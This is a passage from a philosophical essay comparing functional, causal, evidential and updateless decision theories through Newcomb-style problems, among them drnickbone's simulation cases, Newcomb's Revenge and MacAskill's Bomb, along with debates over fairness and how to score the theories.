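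The left button then pays nothing and the right button pays $100, whoever presses them. Two agents who press the same button always get the same amount, so the game satisfies the formal condition. Yet Carl may well win, while Fiona cannot, because she reasons exactly as her copy does and presses the left button too. If she had pressed the right one, so would the copy, and the right button would have paid nothing.

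The condition requires that everyone face the same table of payoffs, but not that the table would have been the same if a particular agent had chosen differently. It would have been the same if Carl had chosen differently, but not if Fiona had.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the game is intuitively unfair to Fiona. They suggest comparing her result in this game with Carl's result in a game of "act differently from Carl". If both agents always choose predictably, both get nothing and the comparison is a draw. But they admit they don't know a principled, general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into its counterpart for another, or whether a counterpart always exists.

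Translating the button game only requires swapping the names of the decision theories, but translation is harder when the rules contain no names. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that Newcomb's problem needs no translation, because its rules mention boxes, not theories. A defender of CDT could say that "takes both boxes" identifies followers of CDT well enough, and that the counterpart for FDT is a problem in which the predictor penalizes whatever FDT recommends. Neither side can settle the dispute by appealing to the translation until someone specifies which features of a scenario have to change.

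Gloria does no better against a copy of herself. Suppose someone tells them both that the left button pays nothing and the right one pays $100. Both press the right button, which makes that statement false. So nobody can give Gloria the true payoff table before she chooses, and her success was guaranteed only if she had it.

### A simulated agent who fills everyone's boxes

In 2012, a writer called drnickbone developed this kind of case in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Problematic Problems for TDT*. Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a forerunner of FDT, and its followers also treat their choice as the output of a computation that may be running elsewhere. The post's first problem goes as follows:

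1. Before the agent enters the room, a predictor simulates a follower of TDT facing this same problem.
2. If the simulated agent took one box, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If she took both, he leaves it empty. The other box holds $1,000 in any case.
3. He truthfully explains all this to the real agent, without telling her what the simulated agent did.
4. The real agent takes one box or both.

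A follower of TDT reasons that the simulated agent will choose as she does. She therefore expects $1,000 if she takes both boxes and $1,000,000 if she takes one, so she takes one. Followers of CDT and EDT can work out that the simulated agent took one box, so the hidden box holds $1,000,000. They take both and get $1,001,000. If the visible box held a little under $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, they would get nearly twice as much as she does.

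In this problem, the predictor ignores the real agent's decision theory. One box pays $1,000,000 and two boxes pay $1,001,000, whoever takes them. By the formal condition, the problem is at least as fair as Newcomb's. The post contrasts it with an openly discriminatory problem, in which the opaque box is empty if the agent follows TDT.

A commenter objects that followers of TDT don't face the same problem as everyone else. The others know that they are not the simulated agent. A follower of TDT can't be sure, since the simulated agent hears the same announcement and reasons in the same way. She lacks this information because of her theory, not because of anything she chooses. The objection has some force, because if the predictor gave the real agent a sign that the simulated agent never saw, a follower of TDT could adopt the policy "take both boxes if there is a sign, and otherwise take one"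 and get $1,001,000 like everyone else.

Other commenters look for the sign in the program's own source code. Two programs, Alice and Bob, could be identical except for a comment giving the program's name. If the predictor reveals that he simulated Alice, then Alice has to take one box, but Bob can see that the simulated program isn't quite his own and can safely take both. drnickbone raises two difficulties. Programs that treat a trivial difference as a reason to choose differently might stop cooperating with near-copies of themselves in cases like the psychological twins. And the predictor could just as well have simulated Bob, so each variant of TDT would still lose in the problem built around it.

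One variant removes the predictor's special interest in TDT. He tosses a fair coin and simulates a follower of CDT if it lands heads and a follower of TDT if it lands tails. He fills the opaque box if the simulated agent took one box. The averages then depend on what the followers of both theories do:

| | Your theory says to take one box | Your theory says to take both |
|---|---|---|
| The other theory says to take one box | $1,000,000 | $501,000 |
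| The other theory says to take both | $500,000 | $1,000 |

Followers of TDT take one box and average $500,000. Followers of CDT take both and average $501,000. The predictor is equally likely to simulate either kind of agent, so it is hard to say that he discriminates. Followers of TDT would do worse by copying CDT, because then everyone would get $1,000. One commenter concludes that followers of CDT make a mistake that costs them less than it costs followers of TDT. An agent gets $499,000 more on average if her own theory recommends one box, whatever the other theory recommends. A follower of CDT would reject that way of counting, because her choice has no effect on a simulation that has already finished.

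"Winning" can mean getting as much as any theory could have brought you in your position, or getting at least as much as everyone else. In the table, followers of TDT win only in the first sense. Another commenter makes the same distinction with a version of Newcomb's problem in which followers of CDT receive an extra billion dollars just for taking part. A follower of TDT can't get as much as they do, but she should still get $1,000,000 rather than $1,000.

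In the button game, Fiona could improve her chances by tossing a coin, provided that her copy tossed one independently. The post's second problem defeats this strategy. There are ten numbered boxes, and the agent may take only one. The predictor runs many simulations of a follower of TDT and puts $1,000,000 in the box she is least likely to take. If several boxes tie, he uses the one with the lowest number. The probabilities of the ten boxes add to 1, so the least likely box can't have a probability above 10%. A follower of TDT therefore does best to choose at random, with each box equally likely. The predictor then puts the money in box 1, and she finds it one time in ten. With a thousand boxes, her chance would be one in a thousand. Anyone else can work out where the money is and take box 1.

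### From "evil" problems to a theorem

Some readers of drnickbone's post worried that the problems involve an endless regress, since the simulated agent must also hear about a simulated agent. A mathematical version of the argument avoids the regress by using provability logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes as a modal logic for investigating what theories of arithmetic can express about provability.

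In this version, an agent may search for proofs about the scenario she is in, but she may not simply run the scenario, because the scenario runs her. A *modal decision theory* is a procedure that can be written down under this restriction. A theorem about fixed points then guarantees that every modal decision theory makes one definite choice in every scenario of the matching kind. The fairness condition becomes

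$$(\vec{a} \leftrightarrow \vec{b}) \rightarrow (\vec{P}(\vec{a}) \leftrightarrow \vec{P}(\vec{b}))$$

which means that if agents $a$ and $b$ perform the same act, problem $P$ gives them the same outcome. A problem is *provably extensional* if the logic proves this statement.

For any modal decision theory $T$, one can now construct an "evil" problem:

1. Work out what $T$ would do in this very problem.
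2. Compare this with what the actual agent does.
3. If the two acts are the same, give the agent the second-best outcome. If they differ, give her the best.

$T$ always gets the second-best outcome, while a very simple agent that always performs some other act gets the best. The problem is provably extensional, because what $T$ would do is a fixed fact that doesn't depend on who is playing. So no modal decision theory does as well as possible on every extensional problem. This proves what the Fiona game gave reason to suspect. If "fair" means only that the same choices bring the same payoffs, no theory of this kind can match or beat every rival in all fair problems.

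A more encouraging theorem concerns modal UDT, a version of updateless decision theory that works as follows:

1. Start with the best outcome.
2. For each possible act in turn, look for a proof that if the agent performs the act, she gets that outcome. Perform the first act for which there is such a proof.
3. If there is none, move on to the next-best outcome and repeat.
4. If no proof turns up for any outcome, perform a default act.

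The agent starts from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. According to the summary of the theorem in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, every provably extensional problem has a formula that makes modal UDT perform optimally once the agent is allowed to use it in her proofs. The formula is a list of true statements about which outcome follows from each act.

Suppose that in the evil problem for ordinary modal UDT, the left button brings the second-best outcome and the right button brings the best. We give a new agent these two facts as axioms. She first looks for a proof that pressing the left button brings the best outcome. If she found one, she would press the left button. Her axioms are true, so anything she proves from them is true, and she would get the best outcome. But the left button brings the second-best outcome, so there is no such proof. She next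 looks for a proof that the right button brings the best outcome, finds it among her axioms, and presses the right button.

This doesn't contradict the result about evil problems. The problem penalizes agents for acting like modal UDT without the extra axioms, and the new agent has those axioms. A different evil problem penalizes the new agent, which would need different axioms for that one.

The theorem's assumptions are strong. Someone has to supply the right axioms for each problem, and these amount to the table of payoffs that Gloria had. The agent must also be able to search for proofs without limit, which requires an imaginary device that can tell whether any given computation will ever finish. And the theorem covers only problems whose payoffs depend on what the agent actually does, which excludes even simple problems whose payoffs depend on what a predictor can *prove* she will do.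 For at least one pair of such problems, no single modal decision theory can do as well as possible on both.

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a stronger version, in which modal UDT does at least as well as a given rival on any provably extensional problem if it can prove what the rival chooses and what outcome the rival gets. An agent facing an evil problem therefore needs to learn only one successful rival's choice and outcome, not the whole table. This suggests that the rival wins because of what it knows, not because it reasons better. A rival that works out the winning act for itself has to finish a calculation about modal UDT that modal UDT can't finish.

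### When more thinking makes an agent poorer

In the *agent simulates predictor* version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can think for longer than the predictor. The predictor fills the opaque box if he can prove, within a fixed number of steps, that she will take only that box. She has time to carry out his entire calculation before choosing.

Suppose that she does so, and then treats the result as settled. She now knows whether the box is full, and she takes both boxes either way to get the extra $1,000. The predictor can't prove that she will take one box, because she won't, so the box is empty and she gets $1,000. A much simpler agent, whose whole program is "take one box", gets $1,000,000.

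UDT doesn't settle what she should do, because the result of a calculation isn't an observation. Its definition doesn't specify whether she should choose as if she hadn't done the calculation. If she adopted the policy of taking one box whatever the result, and the predictor could easily prove that she would keep to it, she would get the million.

The problem is not strictly decision-determined, even though the predictor's rule refers only to her choice and everyone who takes both boxes gets the same $1,000. Suppose an agent takes one box after a calculation so long and complicated that the predictor can't prove what she will do. She finds the box empty, although she made the same choice as the simple agent. Part of the payoff is therefore for being easy to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares's advice to "predictably take one box" makes this easy to miss when the predictor forecasts everyone equally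 well, but here an agent can take one box without being predictable.

It is hard to decide how far an agent should go to accommodate a weak predictor. At the extreme, a predictor might do no calculation and forecast that everyone will take both boxes. He would be right about every two-boxer, but a one-boxer would gain nothing and forgo $1,000. Making oneself predictable stops being worthwhile somewhere between a good predictor and this one, but the formal condition doesn't determine where.

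### Does penalizing the best act penalize CDT?

The strict test classes very few problems as unfair. Some critics think it too readily counts Newcomb's problem as fair, because a predictor who penalises the causally best act penalises followers of CDT as surely as if he had named them. jaek thinks Newcomb's problem punishes rational agents, and doubts that any problem is fair if others in it have copies of the agent or access to her source code.

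jaek's view depends on how the predictor makes his forecasts. If he relies on the agent's own past choices, jaek thinks she should take one box, provided that she expects to meet many predictors. If he relies on the behaviour of similar agents, she should take one box if she cares enough about what those agents will win later. In both cases, her choice has good effects, so CDT can recommend it. jaek objects only to a predictor who simulates the agent in detail, and adds that people never meet one, though an AI might.

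A commenter on jaek's post asks what we gain by calling a problem unfair, and answers that no procedure can do well everywhere, so it is worth doing badly in situations that never occur to do better in those that do. This is a good reason to ignore the superintelligence that favours alphabetical order. It doesn't permanently excuse followers of CDT, because how often agents meet accurate predictors may change.

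Yudkowsky replies more directly to the charge that the predictor penalizes CDT. An agent who always picked the first option in alphabetical order could complain that nature penalizes agents like her, because the first option is seldom the best. Any rule that rewards acts rewards some less than others, and some procedure will always recommend one of the less rewarded acts. If that made a problem unfair to the procedure, no loss would ever count against any procedure. A defender of CDT can answer that her complaint is more specific, because the predictor penalizes the act that really is best. But then she needs an independent argument that taking both boxes is best, and the charge of unfairness adds nothing to that argument.

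Newcomb's problem differs from a game in which a predictor withholds a million dollars from anyone who does what Carl does. If Carl took one box instead of two, the penalty in that game would move to one-boxers, and he would still lose. In Newcomb's problem, the penalty would stay on two-boxers, and he would almost certainly be rich. The Fiona game is rigged and Newcomb's problem isn't, apparently because Carl could escape the penalty in Newcomb's problem by choosing differently, while Fiona couldn't in her game.

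However, the explanation assumes that a forecast or a copy's choice varies along with the agent's own. A defender of CDT holds both fixed and reaches the opposite conclusion, that Carl has an excuse and Fiona does not. Carl's box was already empty because of yesterday's forecast, so taking only that box would have left him with nothing. Fiona's copy had already pressed the left button, so Fiona could have gained $100 by pressing the button she chose not to press.

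## Newcomb's Revenge: payment for a choice in another scenario

A predictor could pay people for what they would do in a scenario other than the one they are in. Schwarz (2022), in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, uses this possibility against the idea that everyone should resolve to be a one-boxer in case they ever meet Newcomb's predictor. According to the argument for resolving, one-boxers and two-boxers fare differently only in Newcomb problems, and there the one-boxers almost always do better. Schwarz replies with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge:

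1. A predictor forecasts what the agent would do in the ordinary Newcomb problem.
2. If he expects her to take both boxes in that problem, he puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box. If he expects her to take one, he leaves it empty.
3. The agent, who knows all this, takes either the opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one holding $1,000.

CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend taking both boxes, because leaving the thousand behind would gain nothing. But if the prediction is right, someone who would take one box in the ordinary problem gets $1,000, and someone who would take both gets $1,001,000. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the one-boxer averages $11,000 and the two-boxer $991,000.

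Schwarz doesn't think the Revenge is "any more or less far-fetched than Newcomb's original Problem". He says we can't tell which of the two we are more likely to face without more information about the world, so we can't tell whether it is better to be a one-boxer. A forum post, *Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory*, describes the same case under another name and adds up the winnings of someone who faces both problems. A follower of CDT gets $1,000 in Newcomb's Problem and $1,001,000 in the Revenge, or $1,002,000 in total, while a follower of FDT gets $1,000,000 and $1,000, or $1,001,000 in total.

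Lewis conjectured that nobody could turn Newcomb's problem around so that two-boxers, rather than one-boxers, would get rich. When Schwarz wrote *Poor one-boxers*, he thought this was difficult, and his pension case only came close. Newcomb's Revenge makes two-boxers rich by rewarding a choice in a different problem, and this reward doesn't change what EDT recommends to someone who believes she is facing the ordinary Newcomb problem.

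### Why it is harder to dismiss than a fine on a theory

A sponsor who fines followers of FDT takes their money regardless of what they would choose. The predictor in the Revenge fills the opaque box based on what people would choose, regardless of which theory they follow. A follower of CDT who would leave the thousand dollars behind out of superstition finds the box empty, and a follower of FDT who would absent-mindedly take both boxes finds it full. A defender of CDT can therefore say that the Revenge punishes one-boxers rather than followers of FDT, just as Yudkowsky and Soares say that Newcomb's problem punishes two-boxers rather than rational agents.

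The Revenge still fails Yudkowsky's test, because everyone in it makes the same choice, yet some leave with a million dollars more than others.

Schwarz sees no reason to think the Revenge less fair than the original. In both, the predictor in effect gives a million dollars to anyone he believes to have a certain disposition. This describes both cases well but omits a difference that matters to a follower of FDT. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts how she will reason about the boxes in front of her, whereas in the Revenge that reasoning has no connection with the million. A follower of CDT will not think this difference matters, because in her view she cannot affect whether she gets the million in either case.

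A commenter on *Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory* finds the case "cheaty" but has trouble saying why, and compares it with another. A predictor tosses a coin, tells the agent that it came up tails, and asks her for $1,000. He says that had it come up heads, he would have paid her $1,000,000 if he expected her to pay on tails. Here too, a payoff depends on what the agent would do in a situation she isn't in, but the commenter doesn't find this case cheaty, perhaps because heads and tails belong to the same problem.

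If that is the difference, we can remove it. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an agent faces Newcomb's problem or the Revenge, and she knows this in advance. She takes both boxes in the Revenge, so she only has to settle what to do in Newcomb's problem. With a perfect predictor, her averages are:

- One box: ½ × $1,000,000 + ½ × $1,000 = $500,500.
- Both boxes: ½ × $1,000 + ½ × $1,001,000 = $501,000.

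A follower of UDT therefore takes both boxes in both problems and does exactly as well as a follower of CDT. One-boxing is the better policy only if the probability of the Revenge is less than 0.999 times the probability of Newcomb's problem. So the Revenge puts a follower of UDT at no disadvantage to a follower of CDT if she considered it when she chose her policy, but it costs her a great deal if she settled on one-boxing without considering it.

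### Does someone have to be misled?

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* answers the Revenge by asking what the predictor tells the agent he simulates. The reply treats the simulated agent and the real one as two instances of the same procedure, whose choices together determine the payoff:

| | Simulated agent takes one box | Simulated agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Real agent takes one box | $0 | $1,000,000 |
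| Real agent takes both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If the simulated agent and the real agent both know about the Revenge, FDT tells each to take both boxes, and the real agent gets $1,001,000. The predictor can make the real agent lose only by convincing the simulated agent that she is facing the ordinary Newcomb problem. According to the post, this violates one of the conditions for a fair test, that agents know in advance what kinds of simulations they might be in.

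The author uses a simpler example to show that such tests are worthless, because any theory can win if we may lie to the agents. Someone tells every agent that option A pays $10 and option B pays nothing, when the truth is the reverse. Followers of CDT, EDT and FDT all choose A and get nothing. "Bad Decision Theory", which does the opposite of whatever CDT recommends, chooses B and gets $10.

In that example, however, the agent who makes the choice has the false belief. In the Revenge, the real agent knows the rules and chooses correctly. If anyone is misled, it is a simulated agent, and Schwarz's story doesn't require one. Schwarz says only that the predictor tried to detect what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem. The predictor might have read an essay she once wrote in defence of one-boxing. He would then have misled nobody, and she would still be a million dollars worse off than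 a two-boxer. The reply therefore applies only if the predictor makes the forecast by simulating the agent.

A commenter on the post accepts that the real agent should know the rules, but asks why the simulated agent should. If she can tell that her answer will fill or empty a box in the Revenge, she can infer that she is probably a simulation. Her answer then no longer shows what she would do in the ordinary problem, which is what the predictor wanted to know. The author responds that she only needs to know that she *might* be a simulation, with accurate probabilities for the simulations that exist, and that the real agent must be equally unsure. The commenter points out that she could then tailor her answer to the Revenge only if she knew that the real agent was probably facing it.

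The author responds with a pair of scenarios. In Mini Newcomb, the visible box holds $1 and the hidden one may hold $1,000. In Bloody Revenge, the amounts are $1 million and $1 billion, and the hidden box is full only if the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes in Mini Newcomb. An agent who follows FDT sees the Mini Newcomb boxes and knows that both scenarios occur. If she is really in Mini Newcomb, taking one box gains her $999. If she is a simulation for Bloody Revenge, taking both gains the real agent $1 billion. She should take one box only if she thinks Bloody Revenge is less than about a millionth as likely as Mini Newcomb.

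As the author says, FDT therefore has no fixed answer to Mini Newcomb considered by itself. Its answer depends on which problems are included and how much weight each has. This protects FDT from the charge that it recommends a losing policy, but it also means that FDT recommends one box in the ordinary Newcomb problem only if cases like the Revenge have little enough weight.

### Newcomb's Apology

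The same post describes a mirror case called Newcomb's Apology. The predictor again forecasts what the agent would do in the ordinary problem, but now he fills the opaque box if he expects her to take one box there. Now the one-boxers are rich. With perfect forecasts, and simulated agents who believe that they are in the ordinary problem, the payoffs are:

| Problem | Follower of FDT | Follower of CDT | FDT's lead |
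|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |
| The Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| The Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

Let $w_N$, $w_R$ and $w_A$ be the weights of the three problems, adding up to 1. FDT's average lead is

$$999{,}000\,w_N - 1{,}000{,}000\,w_R + 1{,}000{,}000\,w_A.$$

If all three weights are equal, FDT leads by $333,000. If the Apology has no weight and the other two problems have equal weight, FDT trails by $500, half the $1,000 difference between the two totals above. In general, FDT falls behind when $w_R$ is greater than $w_A + 0.999\,w_N$, so the payoffs alone don't favour either theory.

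The post argues that the Revenge and the Apology are symmetrical and should therefore have the same weight. They then cancel out, and FDT is ahead as long as Newcomb's problem has any weight. But *Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory* treats the Revenge as symmetrical with Newcomb's problem. It argues that whether the predictor rewards one-boxers or two-boxers depends on his motives, and that nothing makes one motive more likely than the other. On that pairing, CDT is slightly ahead.

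A commenter on that post calls the second symmetry fake, and seems to be right. Unlike Newcomb's problem, the Revenge can't be described without mentioning another decision problem. The two cases differ both in which choice the predictor rewards and in which problem his prediction is about. The Revenge and the Apology differ only in which choice he rewards.

Suppose we reverse Newcomb's problem by making only that change, so that the predictor fills the opaque box if he expects the agent to take both of the boxes *now in front of her*. Every theory then recommends taking both, and everyone gets $1,001,000. If we weight these four cases equally, FDT leads by an average of $249,750, so the symmetry argument, applied consistently, supports FDT.

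But it isn't clear why symmetrical descriptions should have equal weight. If the weights are probabilities, the argument assumes that two possibilities are equally likely when we have no evidence favouring either, and we do have some evidence about why people reward one another. A commenter on Schwarz's post says that people play Newcomb-like games all the time, for instance when they decide whether to trust someone after assessing her character, and that vengeful predictors are rare. If so, FDT has the advantage without any appeal to symmetry. Schwarz answers that such games may be common if people want only money or pleasure, but real people also care about each other, their integrity and their reputation. Someone who would feel terrible about betraying a friend can therefore decide against it without using FDT.

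Neither offers a count, and small errors in the weights can matter a great deal. Suppose the hidden prize in the Revenge and the Apology were $1 billion and the ordinary prize were still $1 million. FDT's lead would then disappear if the Revenge outweighed the Apology by only a thousandth of the weight of Newcomb's problem. No one's estimate of how often vengeful and apologetic predictors turn up is likely to be that precise.

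### Scoring theories by average success

No theory does best in every problem, so any overall comparison has to weight the problems somehow. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) gives a recipe for constructing a problem case against any given theory. Skalse also considers resisting the recipe with a stricter standard for when two agents' decision problems count as equivalent. But a stricter standard would also affect how we compare theories in Newcomb's problem. An FDT follower who says that she and a CDT follower face different problems in the Revenge therefore has to explain why they face the same one in the original.

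Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, proposes that we judge theories directly by their results instead of deriving them from axioms about rational preference. He takes inspiration from the economist Thomas Schelling, who considered a game in which two people in separate rooms each say "heads" or "tails" and win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either answer, so it implies that they should choose at random, which would make them match half the time. Most people say "heads" and therefore match more often than that. Schelling concluded that the best rule they can find is a rational one, however they justify it.

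Greene compares a thought experiment in decision theory with a drug trial, in which researchers vary one thing and see what else changes. If we vary the *act* in Newcomb's problem and hold constant everything it doesn't cause, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. If we instead vary the *theory* an agent follows, starting before the predictor makes his forecast, agents whose theories recommend one box tend to get $1,000,000, and the others $1,000. On this view, a one-boxer can still care only about causes and effects, and she disagrees with a two-boxer about what the experiment should vary.

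A decision problem describes what an agent believes, and we can't run an experiment on beliefs alone. Greene's solution is an *experimental resolution*, an imagined situation in which the agent's probabilities match the real chances, so that we can work out the average results. He points out that philosophers already do this implicitly. The agent's confidence in Nozick's predictor doesn't by itself make anyone rich, so whoever says that one-boxers are rich has assumed that the confidence is justified.

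Greene requires that the agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited capacity to think, and that the rewards don't depend essentially on which theory they follow. The Revenge seems to meet these conditions. The agent facing the boxes knows the rules, and the predictor's rule refers to a choice rather than a theory. Whether she could have known the rules while the predictor was simulating her is a separate question. So Greene's approach, which favours one-boxing, apparently admits a case that Yudkowsky's test excludes. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every acceptable case, and says that one theory is a better guide than another to the extent that it does better in the cases under study. This leaves open which cases to study and how much each should count.

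One of the theories he discusses, Christopher Meacham's *cohesive decision theory*, takes the weights from the agent's own beliefs. A comprehensive strategy $S$ assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face. She follows the strategy with the highest value of

$$\sum_w ic(w : S)\,u(w)$$

where $u(w)$ is the value of a possible world $w$ and $ic(w : S)$ is the probability of that world given the strategy, according to the beliefs she had before she acquired any evidence. A strategy covers the Revenge and the Apology as well as Newcomb's problem, so these initial beliefs determine how much each case counts.

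Greene doubts that anyone could say what the initial beliefs are. If we interpret "given the strategy" causally, as he thinks we should, a one-boxing strategy helps an agent only if she is at a time before the forecast. With a nearly perfect predictor and the usual sums, she should follow it only if the probability that she is at such a time is above about 0.001. But someone who has only initial beliefs has no evidence, including evidence about what day it is. Greene thinks the theory goes wrong even if we can assign a probability, because moving the date of the forecast might change the theory's advice, while one-boxers would still end up rich.

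Other critics doubt that a contest over lifetime success would single out any of the familiar theories as best. MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, observes that the best theory for a parent to want their daughter to follow depends on the world she lives in. If long-dead predictors have filled opaque boxes for her and the parent doesn't know what they contain, the parent should hope that she follows EDT or FDT. If the parent knows but she doesn't, the parent should hope that she follows CDT and gets the extra money. MacAskill adds that a person who tried to make every decision using any of these theories would do very badly, and that people get by on rules of thumb. Greene can avoid this last objection by assuming unlimited thinking, but then the theory that wins need not be a good one for a person to use.

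The result also depends on what the agents want, as Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory*. If each of the psychological twins in Yudkowsky and Soares's example values the other's money as much as her own, cooperating dominates. It brings the pair $2,000,000 rather than $1,001,000 if the other twin cooperates, and $1,001,000 rather than $2,000 if the other defects. Followers of CDT would therefore cooperate, and each would leave with $1,000,000, the same as selfish followers of FDT. If we compared them with selfish followers of CDT, we might credit their theory with money they gained because they care about each other.

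### Each theory wins by its own measure

Even if we agree on a list of problems, we still need to decide what counts as a gain. Bentham's Bulldog, the blogger to whom *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* replies, argued in 2026 that defenders of FDT answer this circularly. They can say that FDT brings an agent the most utility of the kind that depends on the output of her decision procedure. But each theory comes first by its own measure, so a follower of CDT can equally say that CDT brings the most utility of the kind an agent's acts cause, and a follower of EDT can say that EDT does best by the evidential measure.

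MacAskill had made much the same objection earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT appears superior in fair problems, but defenders of CDT think two-boxing has the higher expected utility in Newcomb's problem, so calling FDT superior there assumes the point in dispute. Schwarz finds the circularity in the definition of fairness, which says the outcome must depend only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. If "depend" means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the box. He can vaguely see a third meaning on which followers of FDT do better in many fair problems, though not all, but he thinks it is tailored to FDT.

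In a later comment on the same post, Schwarz extends his practice of comparing only people whose boxes have the same contents. He would compare the results each theory gives across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them, and he says that selfish followers of CDT generally do better on this measure. As before, he admits that he can't prove his test is more adequate. A defender of FDT will complain that the test ignores how rarely followers of CDT would face a full box.

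The charge of circularity can be overstated. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* says that people disagree about which decisions make sense, but almost everyone agrees about which outcomes are better. That is true of money. We don't need a theory to read a bank balance, or to see that followers of FDT have more in the bank than everyone else, if they do. Another commenter asks whether the balance is the outcome of the particular choice or of having followed a certain procedure all along. Circularity arises here, when we decide which balances to compare and what to credit for the difference.

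### What a non-circular score would need

To avoid this circularity, we would have to set the terms of the comparison before knowing its result. We could give all agents the same desires and count what they actually receive rather than what a theory says they should expect. We would also have to estimate how often each problem occurs from evidence independent of the theories being tested, such as observations of how often people meet others who predict their choices and what those predictors reward. Neither Greene nor the dispute over Newcomb's Revenge supplies such observations.

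We would also have to say how agents get into each problem. Abram Demski, who works on UDT, asks for this in a comment on MacAskill's critique. He thinks anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a definite way of predictably putting agents into it, and he would score agents on the whole arrangement, including situations that could have arisen but didn't. Schwarz would then have to specify how often people face the Revenge rather than Newcomb's problem, and what they know about it in advance. With the fair coin, as we saw, a follower of UDT takes both boxes every time and ties with a follower of CDT.

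MacAskill objects to judging choices by the probabilities an agent had at the start. Suppose she expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. She surely shouldn't order avocado just because it once looked better. Demski replies that the policy with the highest expected value at the start was to order whichever she turned out to like. This answers the sandwich example, but the argument for UDT is still circular. When Demski says that UDT gets the most utility, he means the most by its own starting probabilities, which makes the claim true by definition. The claim would be more informative if the starting probabilities matched frequencies that someone had established independently.

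The contest should also not reward advice that nobody can follow. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* describes "Floating Decision Theory", which agrees with CDT except that it tells a person who has fallen off the Empire State Building to float to the ground. Floating would be better than falling, but the theory deserves no credit for recommending it. This requirement may not be neutral, because a two-boxer might say that when her box is empty, telling her to walk away with a million dollars is also advice she can't follow.

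Suppose we settled all this and found that followers of FDT end up richer on average. That would be a good reason to teach FDT to children before any predictor had studied them, and a follower of CDT could agree, because teaching it would cause them to be richer. To conclude that an adult facing two full boxes should leave one behind, we would also need Greene's principle that the rational act is the one recommended by the most successful theory. The score can't establish that principle, because the principle was the reason for scoring theories rather than acts.

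## The bomb and the leg: accepting a certain loss

Under FDT, an agent should leave a visible thousand dollars behind because people who would do so usually find a million beside it. Critics have devised cases in which the same reasoning leads the agent to accept a far greater loss, even though she can see that she will get nothing in return.

### MacAskill's Bomb

The best-known case, called Bomb, comes from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*:

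1. An agent faces two open boxes and must take one. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free.
2. A predictor, now long dead, forecast her choice by running a simulation of her. If he expected her to take Right, he put a bomb in Left that will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. If he expected her to take Left, he left it empty.
3. He errs only once in a trillion trillion forecasts.
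4. He left a note saying that he expected her to take Right and therefore put the bomb in Left.
5. She is the last person in the universe and has a happy life. Nobody will ever predict her choices again.

Given the note, Left means death and Right costs $100, so CDT and EDT both recommend Right. FDT recommends Left because the simulated agent followed the same procedure as the real one. If that procedure had returned "Left", the predictor would almost certainly have forecast Left and planted no bomb.

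Let $L$ be the value of her life in dollars. If her policy is to take Left even after reading such a note, she dies only when the predictor errs, which costs her $10^{-24}L$ on average. If her policy is to take Right after reading the note, she almost always pays $100. Taking Left is therefore the better policy if

$$10^{-24}\,L < 100, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad L < 10^{26}.$$

| | Once she has read the note | As a policy |
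|---|---|---|
| Left | Death | One chance in $10^{24}$ of death |
| Right | Loses $100 | Loses about $100 |

If she values her life at $10 million, the policy of taking Left costs her a thousandth of a trillionth of a cent on average. To prefer the other policy, she would have to value her life at more than $10^{26}$ dollars, about a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year.

MacAskill objects that FDT breaks *Guaranteed Payoffs*, a principle he thinks any plausible decision theory must respect. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the utility of each act should choose the act with the most utility. Because she has no uncertainty, causal and evidential reasoning recommend the same act. FDT breaks the principle because it counts possible worlds where the box is empty in favor of Left, although the agent knows that hers isn't one of them.

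### How much depends on the details

Perhaps nobody should be completely certain of what a note says. MacAskill answers that an agent is certain of whatever belongs to her evidence, and that we could restate the principle for near certainty. In this case, however, she would have to be extremely close to certain. Suppose that one in a million such notes reports a bomb that isn't there. If she is going to take Left, the predictor almost certainly foresaw it, so a false note is much more likely than a real bomb. The probability of a bomb, given the note and given that she takes Left, is about

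$$\frac{10^{-24}}{10^{-6}} = 10^{-18}.$$

EDT would then recommend Left too. If we value a life at $10 million, it recommends Right only when false notes are rarer than about one in ten million trillion. A commenter on MacAskill's critique suggests giving the boxes glass windows, but eyesight isn't that reliable either. So we have to take the story literally and suppose she is certain the bomb is there.

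Another commenter objects that people judge tiny chances of horrible outcomes badly. Most people wouldn't press a button that paid them $100 and had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death. The commenter proposes replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and using a less accurate predictor. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, then on average taking Left costs $10 and taking Right after a warning costs $99. Under FDT, someone who has read the warning should still lose $1,000 when she could lose $100. That breaks Guaranteed Payoffs just as clearly, but it sounds much less mad, so part of the reaction to Bomb is probably horror at being burned to death.

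Another commenter points out that MacAskill also doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. Suppose she sees an empty Left box. Anyone would take it, so the predictor forecasts Left. The real agent then finds a bomb only if the predictor has made a mistake. A policy of taking Right on seeing a bomb costs her $100 once in a trillion trillion times, while a policy of taking Left regardless kills her just as often. FDT and CDT therefore both recommend Right here. FDT recommends Left only if the predictor forecasts what she would do after reading that there *is* a bomb, which we assume from here on. Version C of the cliff had a similar rule.

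### A leg for thirty years awake

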